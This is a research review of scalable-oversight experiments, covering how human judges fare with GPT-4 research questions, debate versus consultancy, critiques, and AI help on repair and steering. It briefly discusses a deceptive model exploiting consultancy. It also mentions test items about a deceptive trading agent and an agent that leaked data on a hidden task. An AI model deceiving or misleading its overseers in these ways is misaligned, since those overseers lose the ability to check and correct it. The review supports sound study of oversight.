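The main experiment removed this ambiguity by showing everyone the same written answers. The 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom, and each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After that, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave a final estimate.

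Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This was the method under test. A participant counted as right if her final probability for the correct option was above 50%. Since GPT-4's answer was fixed and there were only two options, this score measures both the team's final answer and the participant's verdict on GPT-4's answer.

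| | With research questions | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers correct | 73% | 74% |
| Final confidence in the correct option | about 76% | about 79% |

The confidence figures are converted from average log odds, the scale the researchers used. Both groups started at about 54%. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants were on average no more accurate than the model they were checking.

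The researchers designed the experiment to detect an improvement of about 8 points. Participants' scores varied so little that the result is consistent with an improvement of at most a point or two on these questions. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the research questions scored significantly lower, 72% compared with 74%. In the second wave of 39, there was no significant difference.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. The group was tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but in this comparison web research alone was about as accurate as GPT-4 alone, and having both was no better than having either. If people with both had known when their research had settled a question, and had deferred to GPT-4 only when it hadn't, they would have averaged about 86%, by the same arithmetic as before.

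The participants' estimates help to explain why the two sources did not complement each other. After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat useful. But many of them treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, explained that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

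Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The difficulty of the material probably contributed too, since a participant could carefully follow the suggested research questions without getting close to the error. Experts reviewed these questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%.

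The researchers write that these null results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple methods on two-option questions, and did not try stronger ones such as debate over several turns. The bias might be weaker among expert overseers or on material that is easier to check.

### Plain deference as the score to beat

An overseer who always copies the model's answer gets the model's own score, and any oversight method should beat that. Many experiments use a weaker baseline. In *consultancy*, a common baseline in debate research, a single model argues for an answer that the experimenter assigns at random. On two-option questions, the model argues for the wrong answer half the time, so an overseer who always copies it scores 50%. A method can beat this baseline by a wide margin and still do worse than a capable model that gives its own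 best answer.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes letting the model choose which answer to argue for. In the full version, the developer trains the model to pick and justify the answer a non-expert judge will find most convincing, then uses the model's choice as the final answer. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, even a model that wants to deceive must argue for the truth to score well in training. If the two are equally easy to argue for, such a model can give the wrong answer every time, whereas assigning sides at random would still be right half the time.

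One researcher replied to Roger that non-experts often can't tell truth from falsehood when they hear only one side. A model could give such a judge a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or an equally plausible one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge would see both arguments and have to choose. On this view, training a single model to be convincing does not ensure that it will be honest.

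Recchia and colleagues used a simpler version in which the model chose its answer without any special training, and they recommend it as a baseline for future experiments. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than those who simply read a frontier model's own answer and argument. Participants in the 2022 experiment did beat the model's own score, but the model was wrong on at least a third of the questions, and the participants already knew many of the answers on MMLU.

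## What do studies of human judges measure?

In a judging study, the overseer reads what a model has written and gives a verdict on it, but she cannot change it. She may decide whether a claim is true, which of two debaters is right, or whether an AI agent has behaved suspiciously. The experimenter then compares her verdict with a reference answer.

This design is easy to grade and works with thousands of items. It also avoids a difficulty of the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which each participant steered a separate conversation and there was no fixed model output to accept or reject. The result is usually a single percentage of correct verdicts, which depends on how well people judge, how often the model is wrong, and what the experimenter shows the judges.

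### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results, according to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat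 answering the question directly when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge.

Recchia and colleagues note that judges in Khan's experiment agreed more often with a stronger consultant and became less accurate, the opposite of the effect of stronger debaters. This happened because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. That design gives the experimenter as many wrong arguments to study as right ones, but it makes judges less accurate when they defer.

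The results in Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, are detailed enough to show the size of this effect. They had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, over 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions. The language model GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions. Each judge gave a verdict before and after the discussion. Regrouping the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was right gives these figures:

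| | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultant defended the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant defended the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| All consultancy | 448 | 61% | 60% |
| All debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Consultancy seems to have had almost no effect on judges' average accuracy, but it changed many verdicts. A right consultant raised accuracy by 22 points and a wrong one lowered it by 24. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 73% of sessions. They were somewhat discerning, since those who initially disagreed switched to the consultant's answer 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong.

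If the consultant had defended the right answer in 90% of sessions and the judges had reacted in the same way, the judges would have scored 79% instead of 60% without judging any better. Someone who copied the consultant every time would have scored 90%. Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy therefore depends partly on the decision to make the consultant wrong half the time. The rise from 63% to 70% within the debate sessions does not depend on that decision, and deference to a single speaker can't explain it, because the judges heard both sides.

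Carro and colleagues found a similar rise without giving the debaters any private text. Their 507 participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers balanced the sample so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

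These are real corrections, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. Carro and colleagues also tested language models on the statements. Before reading any debate, and without being told to hold a particular belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 chose correctly about 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. All three are weaker than the debaters on standard benchmarks. A person who copied any of them would have beaten the average judge who read a debate by more than 25 percentage points. The experiment shows that debate can move people away from false beliefs, but it doesn't show that debate works better than asking a model and accepting its answer.

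A study can avoid assigning sides by having judges assess an answer that a stronger model actually gave. The share of wrong answers then matches the stronger model's error rate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses this arrangement with models as judges. The judge always sees the problem and the proposed answer, and in the debate condition it also sees a critic's argument.

### Critiques

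A model can also help a judge by pointing out flaws in a piece of work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed self-critique, in which a model criticises its own output for a human evaluator. McAleese and colleagues later built CriticGPT, a model that reviews computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it could not do better than CriticGPT alone.

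A written critique is both a verdict and an artifact. Suppose the council officer reviews the report on water mains, which has three errors, and writes a critique that lists four problems. Two are real errors, in the leakage figure and the cost of pipe, and the other two are complaints about correct figures. Her overall verdict, "flawed", is right. If the engineer compares her list with his own, he will see that she found two of the three errors and made two false accusations. If he grades the critique as a piece of work, he may also ask whether its explanations are clear and whether somebody could use it to correct the report.

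The choice of grade matters because a critic that lists more problems will usually catch more of the real ones but also invent more. Jain and colleagues call this a trade-off between comprehensiveness and hallucination. A grader who records only "flawed" or "sound" can't see this trade-off on a flawed report, because invented problems don't lower the critic's score there.

When a person and a model write a critique together, a grade for its quality is an artifact score for the team, but the work they are criticising remains unchanged. A good score shows that the team can find and explain faults. It does not show whether anyone could then produce a sound report.

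### Opportunity and risk

To find out what human judges add to a model, an experimenter needs to know which items each of them gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected this information in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They recruited 416 raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and gathered 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Each item received three judgements in each of three conditions, one without help and two with different kinds of AI assistance.

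The items come from eight datasets. In one, the rater decides whether an assistant's last message is deceptive. In others, she decides whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, which of two replies a user preferred, or which of four statements about a culture are true. Most answers have a fixed format, and only two datasets call for written ones. The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct.

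The model in this study is another judge, which answers the same questions as the people and did not write the material they are judging. A "model-wrong" item is therefore one the model answered incorrectly, and a person corrects the model by giving the right answer. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Without help, the most common answer among three raters was correct on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was correct on 65.3%. The items divide as follows:

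| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the *opportunity*, the share of items on which the human answer would correct a model error. The 15.5% is the *risk*, the share on which the human answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who always knew whether to believe the human or the model would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. The largest possible gain over the more accurate of the two is always the smaller of opportunity and risk.

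Two judges with the same overall accuracy, say 65%, can correct many of each other's errors, or none if they fail on the same items. The human raters' errors overlapped less with Sonnet's than did those of a second model, Gemini 3 Flash. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were slightly less accurate overall. A less accurate judge may therefore be more useful for catching a particular model's mistakes.

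Realising the opportunity is harder, because nobody knows in advance which answer to believe. Shi and colleagues tried rules that choose the human or the model according to how confident each is, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better single judge and far below the 78.0% ceiling. The model's confidence was only a moderate indicator of when it was wrong, and agreement among the raters was a weaker one.

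### What happened when raters had help

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short justification. The researchers showed the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not simply take the top one. In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then combined all the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

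| | Overall human accuracy | Change on model-right items | Accuracy on model-wrong items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The last two columns split the items by whether the assisting model, Gemini, was right when answering on its own. The subtask method slightly improved raters' overall accuracy, but raters who used it corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. The share of items that raters got right and Gemini got wrong fell from 13.2% to about 8%. As a result, an ideal chooser between the rater's answer and Gemini's would be right on about 71% of items, down from 76.6%.

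On yes-or-no questions, people's accuracy on items the model got wrong is the same as the rate at which they disagree with it. When a question has more than two possible answers, a rater can disagree with the model and still be wrong, so accuracy also depends on whether she can find the right answer.

When the top candidate was wrong and another one on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the choices between replies. In principle, the list should have made it easy to find. The subtask method often left raters little to judge. On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks itself and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

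One deception item involves a trading agent that buys shares after several tips from an insider. The agent tells its manager that it considered the tips but did not act on them directly. The reference answer is "not deceptive", because the message discloses the tips. All three raters without help answered correctly. The three who saw Sonnet's candidates all chose Sonnet's preferred answer, "deceptive", but were less confident on average than the first group. They seem to have deferred to Sonnet despite their doubts.

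The robot tasks show the harm such deference could cause. Raters without help correctly refused 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans went up with help. For most purposes, letting a dangerous plan through is worse than refusing a harmless one, but the accuracy score counts both errors equally.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small; only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, compared with 43 who had subtasks. Each kind of assistance came from a different model, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

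On two datasets, which together make up 39% of the items, the models used to classify items as "model right" or "model wrong" could search the web, but the assistants could not. Raters may therefore have seen advice that differed from the answer used to classify the item. On one of the two, a set of factual search questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate list, perhaps because the assistant's candidates were poor. Still, accuracy on model-wrong items dropped substantially with both methods, and the drop remains when all eight datasets count equally. Assistance probably made people's mistakes more like the model's, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

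Shi and colleagues also describe two errors in how they counted verdicts, which they corrected before reporting the figures above. On the search questions, older ratings had given the group without help about seven answers per item, while the assisted groups had about three. A larger panel's vote is more accurate, so people without help looked better than they were. On the questions about culture, the software rejected answers in unexpected formats. This removed 25.8% of the ratings from people without help and almost none from those with subtasks, which made the subtasks look much better than they were.

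### When does help make people better judges?

Jain and colleagues found a kind of assistance that helped people when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Their raters gave fixed verdicts on sentences from free-form replies that Google's Gemini models had written to users. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating. Over 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual person. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people.

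The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, raters without help averaged 69.3%. Those who saw only the search results and quotations reached 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant improvement.

Splitting the sentences by whether the fact-checker was right explains the difference. With quotations alone, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong, though the second increase was not significant. People who also saw its reasoning and ratings reached 84% to 86% where it was right. But where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group saw two sets of reasoning for opposite ratings, much like a one-round debate. This group did not over-rely on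 the fact-checker, but it also gained nothing where the fact-checker was right.

Raters who read a quotation still have to decide whether it supports the sentence, a step they can skip when they read a verdict such as "inaccurate, 65% confident". This may be why quotations helped even on sentences that the fact-checker could not judge reliably.

Jain and colleagues also had more success than Shi and colleagues in choosing between people and the model. Sending people only the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and giving those people the quotations raised it to 91.3%. The method worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people were more accurate than the fact-checker on those sentences.

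The benefit did not last as the raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its ratings and confidence, made people significantly less accurate. An experiment with novices can therefore overstate how much a method will help experienced reviewers.

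Results were less encouraging on a wider set of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with the model GPT-5-mini on questions from nine sources, including exam questions, long stories and tests of deception. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Choosing between the human and model answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

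Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where the model was least confident. This raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model answered correctly and by 5.3 points on items it answered incorrectly, but only the 17.4-point gain was statistically significant. About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

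Unlike in Shi's study, people did not get worse on the items the model got wrong, possibly because the questions were so hard that people would have answered few of them correctly on their own. The suggestions sometimes helped with checking, such as by giving people one hypothesis to look for in a long text or an answer that was nearly right. But on tedious tasks, people used them as a shortcut. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

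Dividing questions into subtasks raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual searches, but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each of these figures is based on only a few questions, because the 122 test items were spread over eight datasets. Dividing questions made no difference on the three deception datasets, but the small sample has little to do with that. The model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so raters could answer every subtask correctly and learn nothing about what they were supposed to judge.

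### The mix of items

The overall score is an average over items that the model got right and items that it got wrong, so the experimenter's choice of items can decide whether a method appears to work. Take the subtask method in Shi's study, which raised human accuracy by 11.5 points on model-right items and lowered it by 14.4 points on model-wrong ones. If a share *p* of the items are model-wrong, the change in overall accuracy, in points, is

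11.5(1 − *p*) − 14.4*p*.

Gemini was wrong on 36.6% of the items, and at that error rate the observed gain was 2 points. The same people with the same habits would have gained 8.9 points if Gemini had been wrong on 10% of the items, and lost 1.4 points if it had been wrong on half. The method stops raising the overall score once Gemini is wrong on more than 44% of the items.

For the list of candidate answers, the corresponding limit is 31%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, just above the limit, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The two methods therefore had opposite effects on overall accuracy, even though both cut people's accuracy by about 15 points on items the model got wrong.

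Researchers have good reasons for the mix of right and wrong model answers they use, but they choose it in different ways. Rahman and colleagues made the consultant wrong about half the time, Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that models find difficult, and Xu and colleagues tested assistance where the model was least confident. We therefore can't compare their overall scores, or use them to predict how people would do with a model that is wrong one time in fifty. If a study reports accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong, readers can recalculate the average for another mix, as long as people stay equally careful when errors become rarer.

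### Reasons and remedies

A verdict can be right for a bad reason. Rahman and colleagues asked each judge for a written justification, but the accuracy score uses only the choice between true and false. In Jain's study, the researchers counted three of the raters' labels, "inaccurate", "unsupported" and "disputed", as "inaccurate" when scoring. A rater who had found proof that a sentence was false, and so might know what it should say instead, got the same credit as one who had found nothing about it.

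Raters can also lose a point for a correct verdict reached for a correct reason. Shi and colleagues examined a transcript in which raters with help had apparently over-relied on the model by agreeing that an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious, when the reference label was "not suspicious". They found that the agent had leaked data, as the model had described. The label seems to have been based on whether the agent's hidden task succeeded, not whether it behaved suspiciously. A grader who had asked the raters what they found suspicious could have noticed the mistake in the label.

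An overseer who reaches a correct verdict for the correct reason may still only be able to reject the work. The value of a rejection depends on what happens next. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) covers 280 runs of AI-assisted social science research, which three experts graded without knowing how the AI system had been set up. A run counted as a failure if the output that went forward had a critical defect. In one version of the system, a human investigator could refuse to approve a study after finding a flaw in its design, and the researchers counted such a refusal as successfully containing a failure.

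That rule suits a system meant to keep unreliable findings out of print, and it gives the investigator credit for a good verdict. But an investigator who approved nothing would never fail under it. To tell her apart from a skilled reviewer, the experimenter also needs to count the sound studies the team finished.

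## What do studies grade when the overseer repairs or steers the output?

In some experiments the overseer changes the work as well as judging it. She may repair what the model has finished, as when a council officer corrects the leakage figure in a report, or steer the model while it works, as when the officer tells it which districts to cover. Either way, most researchers grade only the finished artifact. Their results show how good the final work was, but rarely whether the overseer could tell good work from bad.

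### Repairing contest programs

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 30 Python programmers debug programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. Eleven were experts, six of them medallists in national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve practice problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones. The whole group worked for a total of 177 hours. The main test used 30 problems.

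One study tested whether people could repair a program more easily after a model had split it into small functions, one for each subtask. The split left the program's output on the tests unchanged, so the bug was still there. In one example, the split put two special cases into their own functions, and the programmers quickly realised that a third was missing.

To find out which splits help, Wen and colleagues defined the *assistive value* of a program as

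*A* = ∫₀ᵀ *q*(*t*) d*t*,

where *q*(*t*) is the share of tests the program passes after a person has worked on it for *t* minutes, and *T* is the length of the session. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests and the session lasts 30 minutes. If somebody fixes it completely after 10 minutes, its assistive value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If the fix takes 25 minutes, the value is 15, and if nobody improves the program, it is 12. The final program is equally good in the first two cases, but the measure also gives credit for speed.

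Assistive value is therefore an artifact score added up over time. It doesn't separate finding a bug from fixing it, because the pass rate stays flat both while a programmer looks for the bug and while she tries to fix it.

The researchers collected examples of splits that had helped people to varying degrees, along with the programmers' comments, and showed them to GPT-4, which then criticised, revised and ranked new splits. With this help, non-experts fully repaired 19 of 30 programs (63.3%), up from 9 (30.0%), and experts repaired 27 (90%), up from 17 (56.7%). Non-experts also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass an average of 68% of their tests.

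These are large gains, but participants never had to give a verdict on whether a program needed work or when it was finished. The researchers had removed every problem that GPT-4's program already solved, so all 30 programs were flawed. They told participants to debug, and the screen showed how many tests the current version passed. In the notation used earlier, *p* and *h* are both 1, so the share of programs fully repaired equals the repair rate *r*. Because none of the programs were sound, there could be no false alarms and no damage.

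An overseer who reviews code in practice has no hidden test suite to show that something is wrong. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers hidden defects of this kind.

Programmers did make one kind of judgement, about the help rather than the program. They looked at two splits of the same program and predicted, without repairing either, which would be easier to work with. The majority of three programmers picked the better split 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing examples from real repairs. Asking people which method they preferred would therefore not have shown which one worked.

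### GPT-4 checks its own programs

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues graded GPT-4 both on judging whether its own programs were correct and on repairing them. This time they used all the problems, 120 from the APPS collection and 96 from CodeContests, including those GPT-4 had already solved.

| | Discrimination score | Programs fully correct after repair | Tests passed after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
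| APPS, original program | 10.2% | 18.3% | 41.5% |
| APPS, split by a fixed rule | 30.0% | 16.7% | 39.2% |
| APPS, split by the learned method | 42.9% | 21.7% | 47.4% |
| CodeContests, original program | 26.7% | 6.3% | 20.1% |
| CodeContests, split by a fixed rule | 46.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| CodeContests, split by the learned method | 62.5% | 12.5% | 26.3% |

The middle column is strict accuracy, the share of programs that pass every test. The last column is partial credit, the average share of tests passed. The paper doesn't define the discrimination score, but on APPS it is probably the hit rate, because GPT-4's first attempts failed on 98 of the 120 problems, and 10.2% and 42.9% match 10 and 42 out of 98. It is less clear what the CodeContests figures measure, because they don't all fit that reading.

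On APPS, the learned method seems to have helped GPT-4 recognise 32 more of its flawed programs, but only four more programs ended up correct. If GPT-4 edited only the programs it flagged and damaged none, it repaired about one in ten of them. On CodeContests, the discrimination score rose by 36 points and strict accuracy by 6.

On APPS, splitting code by a fixed rule that put every loop and if-statement into its own function almost tripled the discrimination score, but the number of correct programs fell from 22 before repair to 20 after it. GPT-4 must have broken at least two programs that had worked. An experimenter who recorded only the verdicts would have recommended this method over no help.

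Even the improvement in verdicts is uncertain, because Wen and colleagues don't report a separate false-alarm rate, and GPT-4 may simply have flagged more code as wrong, including correct code. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current models repair code far better. But the result is direct evidence that the same help can greatly improve an overseer's verdicts while barely improving the artifacts.

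### Steering a requirements document

In repair, the overseer works on a finished output that contains errors. In the website experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the user influences the requirements document before the model has written any of it. She starts with a single request, such as a site for sharing recipes, and the procedure continues as follows:

1. A model turns the request into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as speed, business rules, and user experience. The ends of the branches are small topics to settle.
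2. The model takes the next topic and asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. She can also answer that she doesn't care or doesn't know.
3. It summarises her answers, adds them to a running record of her preferences, and revises the rest of the tree to fit.
4. When no topics are left, a model writes the document from the tree and the record.

To grade the result against what the user wanted, the researchers took real websites, had a language model write a requirements document for each, and treated that document as the user's intent. They then split it into separate requirements, such as "responsive design". The new document's *alignment score* is the share of these requirements that a language model judged it to satisfy.

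The main comparison used 37 websites and a language model as a simulated user. The model had access to the intended requirements but had to answer like a non-expert.

| Model writing the document | No interaction | Ordinary dialogue | Small choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

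Small choices gave the best score with all three models, though with Claude they beat no interaction by only two points. With Claude and Gemini, ordinary dialogue did worse than no interaction. With GPT-5, the 17-point lead of small choices over dialogue may be too large. The dialogue documents' five section scores average 0.569, but their reported overall score is 0.503. For small choices, the section average and the overall score agree. Using section averages, the lead would be 10 points.

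The researchers also had a model build websites from some of the documents. According to a language-model judge, websites based on small choices met 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% for those built without interaction.

There is much less evidence from real users. Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5 using requirements they had supplied. The alignment score rose as the participant answered more questions, but the study didn't test ordinary dialogue for comparison. Almost any method of asking questions should give the model more information over time, so the test doesn't show that this one is better.

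### Getting the intent across

The alignment score measures how well the document reflects the user's wishes. It doesn't measure whether the user would notice a mistake, because the user never has to assess the finished document. The simulated user could see the requirements throughout and only had to pass them on. A real client may not have decided what she wants, or may want something that can't work. If she asks for an insecure login system and the document describes one, the score goes up.

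The score also has no penalty for unwanted additions. A model that listed every feature a recipe site might have would satisfy many of the intended requirements by accident, and the user would receive a document full of features she never asked for. An overseer might rightly call that document flawed.

Steering can require little judgement, as one of the published sessions shows. A real user wanted a tool to monitor how quickly a website loads. The model asked how sensitive the alerts should be, how to define "slow", and which regions to cover, and it marked a recommended option for each question. The user accepted the first two recommendations and made their own choice only on the third. Accepting recommendations may be sensible, but it is close to deference, and the alignment score is the same whether a user has thought about an option or just accepted it.

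Steering without checking also seems to be common outside experiments. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed people who program by describing what they want to a model. The only respondents who said they never check the code before using it were non-developers, while about 45% of professional developers said they always check it.

### Separating steering from judging

In most projects, the same person gives instructions and decides whether the result is good enough. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) separated these jobs in a series of experiments with 737 people. The task was to get GPT-5 to write code that drew a copy of an animal picture. In each round, a *selector* chose between the current version and the previous one, and an *instructor* then told GPT-5 what to change. Either could be a person or an AI model. After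 15 rounds, other people rated how closely the pictures resembled the original.

| Instructor | Selector | Average rating in the last three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | 2.70 |
| Human | AI | 2.88 |
| Human | None, every change kept | 2.26 |
| AI | Human | 2.27 |
| AI | AI | 1.68 |

The selector's choice is a simple verdict, and the picture is the artifact. Replacing the human selector with an AI one did not significantly change the final rating, although the two chose very differently. When a person gave the instructions, human selectors kept the new version 66% of the time and AI selectors 38%. Replacing the human instructor hurt the rating much more. People wrote short instructions about what to change, averaging 18 words, while the AI model wrote about 755 words of detailed description. Limiting the model to 30 words didn't help.

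Judging still matters. Pictures got worse when nobody selected, and when the instructions came from an AI model, a human selector raised the rating from 1.68 to 2.27. Good judgement helps more when the steering is bad, because there are more bad changes to reject.

This setting is also easy for human overseers. Everyone could see the original picture, so a person who knew nothing about the code could see that the elephant's trunk was too short. The council officer, by contrast, has no correct report to compare with the model's. Hu and colleagues show that people can steer well towards something they can see, but not that they can steer work they don't understand.

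### Editing a plan and saying whether to trust it

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) recorded both a verdict and an artifact. An assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking flights, then carried them out in a simulation. About half of the 248 participants could edit the plans first. All 248 said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome, and the researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5.

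| Task | Quality of original plan | Quality after editing | Trusted the original plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 84% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 94% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 86% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

The ranges cover two groups, one of which could also intervene while the assistant carried out the plan. The last column comes from the 127 people who could not edit.

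Trust counted as correct only if the plan scored 5. By that standard, the verdict score was about 50% in every group, which doesn't show that participants trusted nearly everything. Those who could not edit distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the perfect ones, so their verdicts carried no information about which plans were flawed.

The standard is somewhat unfair to them, since a plan can score below 5 and still work. Without human involvement, the assistant completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome. The currency plan is a better test because the task failed every time unless somebody edited the plan. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Even so, 84% of participants trusted it.

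Editing helped with that plan and made most of the others worse. Splitting the faulty step was enough to correct it, but even after editing, the currency task succeeded only 10–13% of the time. On the alarm task, success fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Three of the six plans were already perfect, so editing could only damage them. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Average quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7.

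When people could edit the plan, the trust question seems to have been about the edited version. If so, they were partly judging their own work, and their answers can't show whether they had noticed what was wrong with the assistant's version.

### Following an agent step by step

Two small studies from 2026 let people intervene while an AI agent was working. In both, a new interface led people to find or fix more problems without clearly improving the final work.

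In *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people, most of them not experts in AI agents, supervised an agent that analysed data and trained predictive models. Five saw only the agent's raw logs, five saw summaries and automatic warnings about suspicious steps, and the other five had both of these plus tools for questioning a step and choosing a repair. The experimenters counted a task as successful if the finished analysis ran and contained no mistakes in its main steps.

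People with raw logs succeeded on 5 of 10 tasks, and both groups with warnings succeeded on 9 of 10. People who also had repair tools resolved an average of 2.8 warnings, compared with 0.8 for those who saw the same kind of warnings without the tools. Success was already at 90% without the tools, so resolving more warnings could barely improve the artifact score. Many of the warnings may also have been about things that didn't affect the result. Over half said that the agent had assumed something about the data's structure without checking.

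Participants did not know whether they were working with a weaker or a stronger model, and there was no evidence that they could tell. They could still usually get a sound analysis from the agent.

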